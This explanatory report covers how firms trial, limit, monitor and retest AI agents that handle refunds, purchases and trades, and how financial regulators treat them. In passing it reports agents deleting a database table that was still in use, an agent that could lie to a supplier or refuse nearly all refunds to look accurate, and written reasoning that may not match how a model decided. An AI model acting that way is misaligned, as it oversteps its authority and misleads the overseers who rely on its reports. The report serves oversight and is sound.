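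Profits need a different calculation. For results that can't go beyond known limits, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) starts with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far an average is likely to stray from the truth, and divides the 5% chance of error among all possible trial lengths. A firm could assign half of the 5% to a trial of one decision, a sixth to a trial of two, a twelfth to a trial of three, and so on.

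Suppose each decision of a refund agent gains or loses at most $50. After 1,000 refunds, this recipe puts the true average at most $9.17 below the measured one, compared with $3.87 for a fixed trial. Newer methods apply the betting idea to averages and usually give narrower limits. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes one in which a gambler bets against each possible average, and an average is ruled out once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20.

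A firm can instead use Bayesian statistics, starting with a probability that the agent is profitable and updating it as results arrive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the updated probability doesn't depend on why the data collection stopped. Suppose a trading agent either gains or loses $1 a trade on average, and a $1,000 loss is about 3.5 times as likely if it's the losing kind. After such a loss, the firm should put the chance that the agent is profitable at 22% if it started at 50%, or at 53% if it started at 80%.

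Two firms can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same trial. A firm that wants to convince an auditor should probably use a sequential test, because the test's 5% limit on false acceptance doesn't depend on anyone's starting opinion. Neither method works if the agent's behaviour changes during the trial or if one misunderstanding causes many failures that the calculation treats as independent.

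### Many small decisions or a few large ones

Smaller decisions usually make a loss budget last longer. If the trading agent halves the size of every trade, its average gain and its standard deviation both halve. Each trade still provides as much evidence about whether the agent is profitable, but the chance that bad luck uses up the $1,000 falls from 29% to 8%.

Fixed costs limit how far the firm can shrink its trades. The last column of the table is based on an assumed gain of $1.30 on a full-size trade, before a 30-cent fee that is the same for trades of any size.

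| Size of each trade | Chance of hitting the limit, no fee | Chance of hitting the limit, 30-cent fee |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 29% | 29% |
| Half | 8% | 17% |
| Quarter | 0.7% | 61% |

At a quarter of the normal trade size, the fee takes almost all the profit, and an agent that would do well with full-size trades will probably fail the trial. With the fee, a fixed trial would need about 20,200 half-size trades to show a profit, compared with 9,900 full-size trades. The firm could leave the fee out of the trial's results and subtract it when estimating the full-size profit, but this assumes that nothing else changes with trade size.

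A cap on each decision can also reduce the sample a trial needs, as the $900 limit did for the shop's orders. If software limits each loss to $100 instead of $500, the owner can accept a failure rate of 5% for the same average loss. An agent can then pass with 59 clean invoices instead of 299, on a budget of $100. The good agent passes this trial 94% of the time.

The result holds only for decisions within the cap. An agent that passes a trial on invoices of up to $100 may have seen only familiar suppliers and standard terms. Larger invoices may involve deposits, part-deliveries and disputes, and the 59 trial invoices provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle those.

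In trading, a large order also moves the price against the trader, an effect called market impact. A common rule of thumb is that this movement grows with the square root of the order's size. Suppose an agent's $1,000 trades move the price by 0.02% and earn 0.1% after that impact. Its $100,000 trades would move the price by about 0.2%, so it would lose about 0.08% on each, which no number of $1,000 trades would have revealed.

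Larger stakes also attract attackers. If a convincing fake invoice takes $200 of work and has a 10% chance of success, the average return is only $10 when the agent can pay at most $100, so a criminal won't bother. With a limit of $5,000, the average return is $500. The low-stakes trial may contain no attacks, so the shop should test the agent with its own fake invoices before it raises the limit.

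In *Demonstration Experiments*, Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026) consider how to run a trial when the only aim is to show that something beats a threshold. Adapting the trial to early results helps little if there is one option and all cases are similar, but it can help a lot if results differ between kinds of case. The shop could spend more of its budget on the suppliers with which the agent seems to do best, using a statistical test that accounts for this choice. A pass would then show only that the agent is good enough for some suppliers.

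### One long run or several short ones

Suppose the trading firm has $3,000 to risk. In one run with the whole budget, bad luck stops the profitable agent 2% of the time. In three independent runs with $1,000 each, the chance that all three stop is still 2%, but the chance that at least one stops is 64%. The firm has to decide beforehand whether one stopped run means the agent fails. If it does, the trial will reject most good agents.

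Several short runs are more useful than one long run when an agent can get stuck on a false belief. If the agent misreads a price feed and loses $50 on every trade, one long run uses up the whole $3,000 loss limit in 60 trades. If each run has a $1,000 limit instead, the first ends after 20 trades and the next starts without the false belief, so the firm learns whether the fault recurs. But runs on the same days in the same market aren't independent, and short runs miss faults that take months to develop.

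When the firm combines the runs, it should divide the total profit by the total number of decisions. In the earlier example with two $10 decisions, this gives the true value of zero over many trials, while averaging the trials' averages gives −$2.50. Leaving out the stopped trials would be worse, since the rest average a gain of $5 per decision. *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (Schou and Marschner, 2011) examined the effect of similar exclusions when researchers combine medical studies.

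### Conservative bandits

A firm with a profitable process can pay for its experiments as it goes. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among several options and learn from the results, but ordinary ones may lose a lot of money at first. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) presents one that experiments only while its total results don't fall too far below a baseline. The paper's example is a company that can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time.

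The kettle shop's present process earns an average of $80 an order. If the owner accepts a 10% reduction, total expected profit must stay above $72 times the number of orders. Each order through the present process therefore adds $8 to an allowance for experiments.

Before each order, the algorithm picks the option with the highest plausible average, which may be the untested agent. It then checks whether the allowance would stay positive if every option were as bad as the data so far permit. If so, it uses that option, and otherwise it uses the present process. At first there are no data on the agent, so the algorithm assumes that an order will earn $0, which would use up $72 of the allowance. The present process has to place nine orders to build up that amount. Once the data show that the agent earns at least $60 an order, each order uses only $12. Once they show that it earns more than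 $72, the agent can place every order.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the firm chooses in advance, the total stays above the limit after every order, not only at the end. Staying above the limit reduces profit, and a stricter limit reduces it more. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the method to decisions that depend on the details of each case. They prove that the total profit lost to caution stops growing after a certain point.

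The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each option's true average stays the same. A model update or a change in the market can break this.
- Very large results are rare. A fake supplier who takes $10,000 can break this unless the shop caps each payment.
- No option has a true average below zero. If an agent could lose $900 on an average order, the present process would have to place 122 orders to pay for the agent's first.
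- The baseline is safe to use at any time.

The limit also applies to expected profit, not actual profit. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that no algorithm can guarantee actual results in general, since even the best possible policy may do badly by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to actual results, but assumes that the baseline always pays the same known amount.

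These methods can also be slow. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm often uses the baseline for a very long time before it experiments. Shin and colleagues show that because a bandit algorithm gives an agent more work after good results, the simple average of the agent's results tends to be too low. A firm should judge the agent by a confidence sequence instead.

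An allowance of 10% grows with the number of orders, reaching $8,000 after 1,000 orders. With a fixed budget, such as $1,000, Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard". Riou and colleagues add that many practical problems have no safe option to fall back on. A conservative bandit therefore suits a shop with a profitable ordering process, but not a new café with no other income.

### Setting the budget

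The budget has an upper limit, which is the most the firm can afford to lose, and a lower limit, below which the trial would reject too many good agents. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the lower limit. If the firm accepts a 5% chance of stopping an agent with an average gain of μ, it needs

B ≈ 3σ²/(2μ)

For the trading agent, that is $2,400. If the firm can afford to lose only $1,000, it can make smaller trades, cap the loss on each one or collect more evidence in shadow mode first. If it runs the trial with full-size trades anyway, it should expect to reject a good agent more than a quarter of the time.

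Losses that haven't appeared yet also count against the limit. Suppose the invoice agent pays 50 invoices a week and a failure takes three weeks to show. With a 1% failure rate, the latest 150 invoices include an average of $750 in losses that haven't shown up yet. A $1,000 budget could be mostly gone before the owner sees the first failure. She could have the agent work in small batches and wait for the results of each batch before starting the next.

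The last decision can also take the loss far past the limit. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes software that cautiously estimates the cost of each action beforehand and allows it only if that cost fits within the remaining budget. A separate cap on single payments keeps a large budget from making large refunds routine. In four test settings, including refunds and database changes, the budget needed to release half of the agent's authority varied by a factor of 22, so a budget that works for refunds may be useless for another task.

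The firm also has to say where it measures losses from, which for the $2,400 budget is the starting balance. Many traders measure from the highest balance so far, which is much stricter because even a profitable agent's largest fall from a peak keeps growing over time. A formula in *Limiting Distribution of Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Drift* gives an average largest fall for this agent of about $2,500 over 10,000 trades and $4,300 over 100,000, so a $2,400 limit measured from the peak would eventually stop every such agent.

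### When the budget runs out without a verdict

Suppose the shop's trial ends with its second failure on invoice 300. The agent hasn't met the standard, so it gets no authority. But the trial hasn't shown that the agent's failure rate is above the 1% standard either. Allowing for the stopping rule, the plausible failure rates run from about 0.1% to 1.6%, with 95% confidence at each end.

The owner should record this as "not shown" and report the stopping rule, the number of invoices, both failures, the total loss and any results still to come. She should also give the corrected estimate of 0.33% with its range. Medical trials often fall short of this. Walter and colleagues found that 58% of 52 trials that stopped because success looked unlikely had not set formal stopping criteria in advance. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that only three of 46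 trials that stopped early reported corrected estimates.

The owner may then wonder whether another $500 would be well spent. If she used the sequential test, the score is now 0.15, and the agent needs 542 more clean invoices to reach 20. Medical researchers call the chance of success, given the results so far, conditional power. It is 58% if the true failure rate is the 0.1% she hoped for, 16% if it is the corrected 0.33%, and 3% if it is the uncorrected 0.67%. According to Walter and colleagues, trials typically stop when this chance is below 10% to 15% under the original assumption. By that standard she could continue, but the corrected estimate suggests she would probably lose the $500 and still have no verdict.

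## How should an agent's authority be widened, and when withdrawn?

An organisation should widen an AI agent's authority one step at a time, with new evidence for each step. It should narrow that authority as soon as a warning sign chosen in advance appears, because a real fault can grow quickly, while a false alarm adds a few days of human work.

### From past cases to live refunds

Suppose the kitchenware shop has grown and now receives 100 refund requests a day, averaging $20 each. It wants an agent to handle them.

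The shop starts by replaying 1,000 of last year's requests, giving the agent only the information staff had at the time. Replay risks no money and quickly exposes an agent that misreads the refund policy. But the old conversations are fixed, so if the agent asks for a photo of the broken kettle, the shop can't know what the customer would have sent.

In shadow mode, staff still make the decisions while the shop tests the agent on current products, current fraud and its real databases. This doesn't show how customers would react to the agent's decisions, because they never see them. Suppose the agent would wrongly approve one of 100 requests a day, from a customer who claims a broken handle without proof. After release, customers tell each other that the claim works, and ten more people a day try it. The agent then wrongly refunds 11 of 110 requests a day.

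Shadow mode also can't show the shop a purchasing agent's mistakes that would build up over several days, because the agent never works from the stock its own orders would have produced. If the agent would have ordered 40 kettles on Monday but the manager ordered none, on Tuesday the agent works from the stock that the manager's decision left.

Next, the agent writes to customers and prepares each refund for a member of staff to approve. The shop learns how customers respond and whether the payment software does what the agent intended. Because the results depend on both the agent and the reviewer, the shop should record each proposal before anyone corrects it, and have reviewers decide some requests before they see the proposal. It can also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which it needs for the cost-of-approval rule.

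The agent then grants refunds of up to $50 on its own. The shop can now see, for the first time, what happens when nobody stops a mistake. Staff later check a random sample of the agent's decisions, including refusals, because many customers who are wrongly refused will give up without complaining. As in the trial with capped invoices, the results are weak evidence of how the agent would handle larger refunds.

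The shop therefore needs new evidence each time it raises the limit. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 requests are for $50 to $100. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, the agent needs 299 decisions without a failure to show that it fails on fewer than 1%. Collecting that many in the new range takes about 37 days. The agent could pass in three days if the shop counted requests of every size, but almost all of them would be small refunds. Before it raises the limit, the shop can gather much of the evidence by having staff approve the agent's proposals in the new range.

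### Limits that add up

A limit on each transaction does not cap total losses when an agent makes many small commitments. If a fault made the refund agent grant 40 refunds of $50 an hour, the shop would lose $48,000 in a day without breaking a $50 limit. The shop needs several limits, each covering losses that the others do not.

| Limit | Example | A loss it stops | A loss it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
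| Per transaction | $50 | One $500 refund | Ten $50 refunds |
| Per counterparty | $100 a month for each customer | One customer who keeps asking | A fraudster with 50 accounts |
| Per day | $3,000 | A fault that approves everything overnight | An extra $500 a day for weeks |
| In total, until the next review | $50,000 | Slow losses that stay under the daily limit | Anything within the total |

The shop normally refunds at most about $2,000 a day, so the daily limit leaves room for a busy day. If fraud adds $500 a day, the agent stays under the daily limit but reaches the total after 20 days instead of 25, which prompts an early review.

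Chen tested what happens when someone splits a large refund. The software that checks each action against the loss budget sets aside 1.5 times the amount above $50. For a $500 refund, it sets aside 1.5 × $450, or $675, which exceeds a $500 budget, so it blocks the refund. Ten $50 coupons also total $500, but when the software checked each coupon separately, it set aside nothing and released them all.

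Chen's solution is to add up what the agent has committed to each customer over a period. The tenth coupon then brings the total set aside to $675, the same as for the single refund. Even so, the first seven coupons, worth $350, would fit within the $500 budget, so Chen prices the whole set before releasing any. That works if the agent submits the coupons together, but not if a customer asks for one a day, because the software can't price requests that haven't arrived.

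Several agents may also share a limit. If two copies of the refund agent each check the limit when $100 is left, and each pay out $100, they overspend by $100. Chen's software prevents this by reserving the money in a shared record before either agent can pay.

Besides spending caps, payment software can enforce limits on counterparties, assets and time windows, and it can revoke an agent's access (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*). In Gong's example, an agent buying a price feed checks that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is below its cap, then pays and files the receipt with its risk report. Fixed software can check all of these steps, but deciding whether the purchase was sensible takes judgement, and Gong would pass doubtful cases to a person.

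### How losses grow with authority

Chen's refund simulation measures how much authority an agent gets from a given budget and what that authority costs. Its five cases are an ordinary return, a suspicious refund without a return, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. If an action would exceed the remaining budget, the software replaces it with a safer one, such as a draft refund for a person to approve.

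The loss model counts issuing wrongful refunds, worsening a fraud and breaking compliance rules as losses. It also counts refusing a legitimate request, as a stand-in for lost customers, because otherwise software that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Authority in the table is a weighted share, with riskier actions and larger sums counting for more. The last column shows each increase in loss divided by the increase in authority.

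| Budget | Authority released | Average loss | Extra loss per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 20% | $13 | – |
| 200 | 40% | $42 | $1.45 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 | $0.43 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 | $6.79 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 | $6.74 |

Above a budget of 400, each increase in authority adds much more to losses, so 400 would be a natural place to pause. A fixed cap on each action released 75% of authority with an average loss of $287, while a budget of 700 released slightly more with about half the loss. However, Chen reports only one such cap, and another might have done better.

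Losses rise at every step, even though the model counts wrongful refusals as a cost. A shop that looked only at losses would choose the smallest budget, so it also has to estimate how much staff time and delay each step saves.

The simulator is also very small. Average loss rises by $95 between budgets of 400 and 700, which is $475 over the five cases, and a single bad refund could explain that. Repeating the simulation adds no evidence about chance, because the same inputs always give the same result. Chen describes the loss model as synthetic and doesn't present the figures as typical of the industry. A shop could copy the method, but it should rebuild the table from its own cases.

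### Scoring agents by autonomy and impact

A firm with dozens of agents may want a quicker way to decide which need the most scrutiny. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong action could do, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total points for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more get the strictest tests, and those below 15.2 get the lightest.

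Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 5. It has two tools for reading internal data and one for paying refunds, so T is 6. It scores 5.4 when staff approve every refund and 14.4 when they see only the exceptions. With full autonomy, it scores 17.4 and moves into the middle tier, where the firm must collect at least 200 samples of its reasoning before release, instead of 50.

Narayanan and Nagaraj haven't validated the weights against losses. They chose the weights and cut-offs themselves and tested the system on 17 invented agents with synthetic data. The test showed that the software applied the rules as designed, but not that agents with higher scores lose more money. To find that out, a firm would have to score many real agents and follow their losses.

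One example suggests that the cut-offs need adjusting. In it, an agent that can place trades has an impact of 10 and one trading tool. Its trades go through after a timeout unless a person steps in, which counts as an autonomy of 2. The agent scores only 14, so it gets the lightest tests.

The score also doesn't show how much money an agent may commit, and it doesn't change with the agent's performance. Chen's budget is measured in losses and shrinks as the agent uses it, but it requires an estimate of the possible loss from every action. A firm could use a score to decide how much testing an agent needs and a budget to limit what it can lose.

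### Detecting a decline

An agent that passed its trial can get worse as products, customers and fraud change. A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect this by adding up excess errors and raising an alarm when the sum reaches a set level.

Suppose the warehouse inspects returned goods, so the shop learns which refunds were wrong. The agent normally makes one wrong refund a day. The shop allows for two a day, halfway between the normal rate and a tripled one, and updates the chart each evening:

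new score = old score + wrong refunds today − 2, or zero if that is negative

If the agent makes 1, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 3 wrong refunds over six days, its daily scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4. An alarm with a threshold of 4 goes off on the sixth day.

A lower alarm level catches a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The table gives averages, assuming the agent makes 100 refunds a day and errors are independent. The last column adds $200 of staff time for each false alarm and $40 for each extra wrong refund before the alarm, over a year in which the error rate doubles once.

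| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Days to detect a doubled error rate | Days to detect a tripled error rate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 days | 3 | 2 | $5,900 |
| 3 | 5 months | 9 | 3 | $830 |
| 4 | 19 months | 14 | 4 | $690 |
| 5 | Nearly 6 years | 20 | 5 | $840 |

The shop should set the alarm at about 4. If each wrong refund cost $400 instead of $40, a level of 2 would be cheapest, because delay would matter more than false alarms. If returned goods take ten days to arrive, every detection takes ten days longer.

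The chart counts errors, so one that causes a very large loss counts the same as any other. Wrongful refusals need a separate chart, since an agent could reduce its wrong refunds by refusing almost everyone.

Narayanan and Nagaraj try to detect changes before they affect results. Their monitor compares an agent's written reasoning with samples from its testing, and the firm chooses how often normal variation may trigger a warning. In their simulation, a common method of setting the warning threshold flagged about 90% of normal periods for the riskiest agents instead of the intended 5%, because it did not account for the 100 recent samples varying more than the 500 from testing. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may differ from how it reached a decision, so the monitor can only supplement a count of errors.

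### Withdrawing authority

Narayanan and Nagaraj separate a warning from a suspension. A moderate change prompts a person to review recent cases, while a large or lasting one takes the agent out of service. The refund shop could use its chart the same way, with a manager reading the latest refunds when the score reaches 3. At 5, the software would require human approval again without waiting for the manager to find the cause.

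Some events should end unsupervised decisions at once, whatever the chart shows. For the shop, these might include a payment to an unlisted account, a proven lie to a customer, or a failure in another agent whose work this one relies on. When one agent failed in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the software blocked the six others that depended on it, directly or through other agents. A purchasing agent should likewise stop if the agent that counts stock becomes unreliable, even if the purchasing agent passes its own tests. For fast decisions such as trades, software has to stop the agent, because a fault can ruin a firm within an hour, as one nearly did to the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

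Withdrawing an agent's authority works only if people can take over its work. Handling 100 refunds a day at three minutes each takes five hours of staff time, so a shop that has moved all its refund staff to other jobs may hesitate to suspend the agent. The shop should keep enough trained people available and practise handing the work over to them. It also has to deal with commitments the agent has already made, such as store credit that customers haven't spent.

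After fixing the fault, the shop should restart the agent at the low limit and require new evidence before raising the limit, because the clean record from before the fault belongs to a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

### When the model changes

A new model can change decisions even when the firm changes nothing else. Han gave 32 constructed cases in credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management to four Claude Opus models released over 185 days. The second model made the same decisions as the first, but the third and fourth each changed three of the 32. The changes were in different cases and always towards more caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The sample is small, and a changed decision may be a better one, but the firm would no longer be using the agent it had tested.

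Overall accuracy can hide such changes. When Han retrained a simple credit model on more data, its accuracy measure fell only from 0.7901 to 0.7899, but 23 of its 1,937 decisions changed. All 23 applicants had scores close to a cutoff. A retest should therefore include many borderline cases, such as refund requests just inside the return period.

Agents with the same authority can also pose different risks. In a live database test, Chen gave three models a budget large enough to delete a table that was still in use. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two.

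How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what it measured. Tests of the payment limits still count if that software is unchanged, and so do records of how often fraudsters target the shop. Evidence about the agent's judgement is much less safe to reuse. Suppose a trial showed that the old model fails on at most 1% of refunds. The shop replays 1,000 requests, and the new model decides 20 differently. If all 20 changes are mistakes, the new model's failure rate could be about 3%, even though the two models agree on 98% of the requests.

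If staff examine the 20 changes and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% of requests for new mistakes, which brings the upper bound on the total failure rate to about 1.3%. The old model's pass can therefore carry over to the new one only if the old model passed by at least about 0.3 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the replayed requests resemble future ones.

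The results of an unfinished trial are harder to reuse. If the provider replaces the model after 200 of the 299 clean decisions, the shop should start again from zero for a decision with serious consequences. Otherwise, it could count each old decision as half a new one and require 199 more. Medical statisticians sometimes discount earlier data this way, but nothing in the trial shows that half is the right discount.

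The shop has three options, and each suits different circumstances.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | A very different model, a new tool that moves money, or losses the firm couldn't survive | The next update may arrive before the test ends |
| Partial retest (replay, stress tests and a short period at a low limit) | An update that changes few decisions, with limits that keep losses small | It may miss rare failures and new customer behaviour |
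| Keeping the old version | A trial that is nearly complete, or past decisions the firm must be able to reproduce | The provider may retire it, and its known faults remain |

Narayanan and Nagaraj favour the strictest response: they would suspend an agent whenever its underlying model changes and revalidate it fully, with no exceptions for the two riskier tiers. They would also revalidate an agent when its standing instructions change. Han's results support doing so when the way agents work together changes, since one agent and a team of ten, using the same small model on the same cases, agreed on only 16 of 32 decisions.

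Full retesting may never end. Han's releases came about two months apart, and the refund agent needs 37 days to demonstrate its reliability in a single price range, so an agent that had to start over with every release might spend most of its time being tested. Bhati's open research questions include how reliability evidence can remain valid after such changes.

Most firms would do best to keep the old version working while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same cases. The new version can then take over with a low limit, which the firm can raise faster if few decisions have changed. Before starting a trial, the firm should ask how long the provider will keep the model available, and choose a model that will remain available well after the trial ends. It should also save the exact settings and records, although these may not be enough to reproduce old decisions. Han found that Claude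 Opus 5 no longer accepted the setting that reduces random variation in a model's answers.

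## What do regulators require, and who bears the losses?

Financial regulators expect firms to limit what an AI agent can do and to keep people accountable for it, but they generally leave firms to decide how good the agent has to be. When an agent makes a mistake, the firm that gave it authority usually bears the loss first. The firm can pass some of that loss to an AI supplier or an insurer only if a contract allows it.

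### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The broadest guidance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which in June 2026 published a draft of 12 practices for firms adopting AI, followed by the final text on 15 October. The guidance isn't binding, because under the FSB's charter its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. In the draft, the FSB describes the practices as a menu and says that following them doesn't excuse a firm from local law.

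The draft recommends that, where possible, firms set performance thresholds before they see an agent's outputs. A firm that already knows its agent gets 1.4% of payments wrong can easily convince itself that 1.5% is acceptable. The thresholds should separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that show a serious problem. The FSB accepts that setting thresholds is harder for agents than for older models, because the firm has to judge the agent's actions as well as whether it reached its goal. For example, the kettle shop's agent might get a good price by lying to a supplier, which would be unacceptable even though the agent reached its goal.

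One of the draft's case studies shows why a firm also needs a baseline to compare a new model against. A large international bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the non-AI model already in use. In tests, the new model didn't consistently do better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the old one.

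For agents that handle money, especially customers' money, the draft suggests requiring approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests that firms keep records of agents' transactions and have a person carry out payments instead of giving agents direct access to payment systems. The draft doesn't specify the value, but a firm can estimate it with the cost-of-approval rule. With the kettle shop's numbers, one reviewer was worth having when an error cost more than about $340. A second reviewer sees only the errors the first one missed. If she independently catches 60% of those, she is worth having when an error costs more than about $840. If she trusts her colleague and catches only 20%, the figure rises to about $2,500.

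The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text. CNA reports that the FSB cited feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents pose. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and it calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the right amount of oversight depends on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

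A trigger can therefore depend on more than the amount. The kettle shop might require approval for any payment to a new bank account, even a $30 one, because a criminal may use a small payment to test whether a fake account works. A $900 order from a supplier the shop has used for years could go through without approval.

The FSB also dropped the draft's advice that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls to them. The final text instead warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because comparing agents to employees encourages misplaced trust. A manager can reasonably assume that a clerk who has handled 1,000 refunds well won't suddenly promise to deliver a parcel in person, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did. The clerk also won't change overnight, but the final text notes that agents'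 capabilities "can also change over time", especially when they get new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm should therefore review its triggers whenever it gives an agent a new tool.

Some of the staff controls remain useful. The draft advises firms to give each agent only the permissions it needs for its task, and its own identifier so that they can trace its actions. It also recommends that the people who build an AI system not monitor it after release.

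### The industry's objections

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms in Europe, Asia and North America, broadly supported the draft. In its July response, GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to make clear that the practices and case studies were examples. It worried that supervisors might otherwise expect every firm to adopt a voluntary practice, and that a bank that had chosen a different control would have to defend its choice.

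GFMA also objected to any wording that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing can work better for low-risk uses than manual checks that add nothing. The evidence on human reviewers supports this for small, reversible decisions.

The argument is weaker when a firm judges risk one decision at a time, because many small refunds can add up to a large loss. GFMA also suggested that, for lower-risk uses, the business team could do the testing and monitoring without the firm's separate risk staff. That saves money, but the team that wants to use the agent would also decide whether it passed. As a cheap compromise, the risk staff could set the threshold for passing and the business team could run the test.

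GFMA also asked the FSB not to assume that replacing an existing process with AI makes the process riskier. If a firm's clerks pay 2% of invoices wrongly and an agent pays 1% wrongly, with losses of similar size, keeping the clerks is riskier. A supervisor who looked only at the agent's errors would miss this.

Large firms also struggle with rules that differ between countries. GFMA reported that even basic definitions vary, so a bank may need several sets of documents for the same agent. International guidance could help, but only if national regulators adopt similar versions of it.

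### Guidance in the UK, the US and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said since April 2024 that it won't introduce rules specific to AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Its existing rules, such as those on the treatment of customers, apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the regulators weren't doing enough.

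The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, looks at how AI may change retail finance and places AI systems on a scale of autonomy. Such a scale helps a firm describe how much authority it is giving an agent, but the firm still needs evidence that the agent can be trusted with it. The FCA's live testing scheme may help provide that evidence. Firms in the scheme try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support, and remain responsible for following its rules.

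US bank regulators have had guidance on the risks of models since 2011. They ask banks to have each model challenged by people independent of its developers, to compare its predictions with what happened, and to keep monitoring it. The regulators issued new guidance in 2026, which the FSB's draft cites among its sources on testing models. These methods suit a credit score better than an agent, because a score is one number that a bank can check against repayment, while an agent's mistake may lie anywhere in a series of actions.

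The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under the proposal, a financial firm would assess each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, then apply stronger controls to the riskier uses. An agent that drafts refund emails would need much less testing than one that approves mortgages, even if both used the same model.

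### What hard limits are for

Trading has binding rules, mostly because software was trading without human approval long before AI agents existed. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. The broker's software must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, is clearly the wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate. A broker generally can't leave these controls to its customer. If a hedge fund's AI agent sends an order for clearly the wrong size, the broker's software should therefore block it even if the fund has no controls of its own.

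Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, showed what can happen without such limits. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a Knight technician failed to install new order-routing software on one of the firm's eight servers before 1 August 2012. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on that server. The old function was meant to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but an earlier change had broken that check.

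When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which began buying and selling continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had two chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on the emails. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to run the old function too, which made the problem worse.

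The trades averaged about 1,500 a second, too many for anyone to approve. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares, but it hadn't linked the limit to software that would stop the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that low would probably have interrupted normal business, but at the same rate, an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the servers after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million.

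The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5. Knight's software wasn't an AI agent, but the kind of limit the rule requires would also work for one, because it blocks orders that exceed it whether the cause is a misread price feed, a successful fraud or an unfinished software update.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 goes further by requiring an investment firm that trades by algorithm to test the algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially updating it. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must then start with preset limits on things such as the number of securities, the size of orders and the algorithm's positions. It must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

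These rules apply to any computer program that decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement, so they cover an AI agent that trades shares this way. The requirement to retest could be demanding for a firm that uses one. If the firm's AI supplier releases a new model every two months, the firm has to decide each time whether switching is a substantial update. A new model can change the agent's decisions even when its instructions stay the same, so it is usually safer to treat the switch as substantial and retest.

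### Automated credit decisions in the EU

In lending, EU law protects the applicant more than the lender. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, as a refusal of credit can. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the applicant give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

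A lender can't avoid EU rules on automated decisions by adding a person who simply follows the computer. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the German agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score that a lender relies on heavily in deciding whether to lend. A bank whose loan officers approve nearly everything an agent recommends therefore runs a legal risk as well as a practical one.

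The new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers the right to ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those duties to December 2027.

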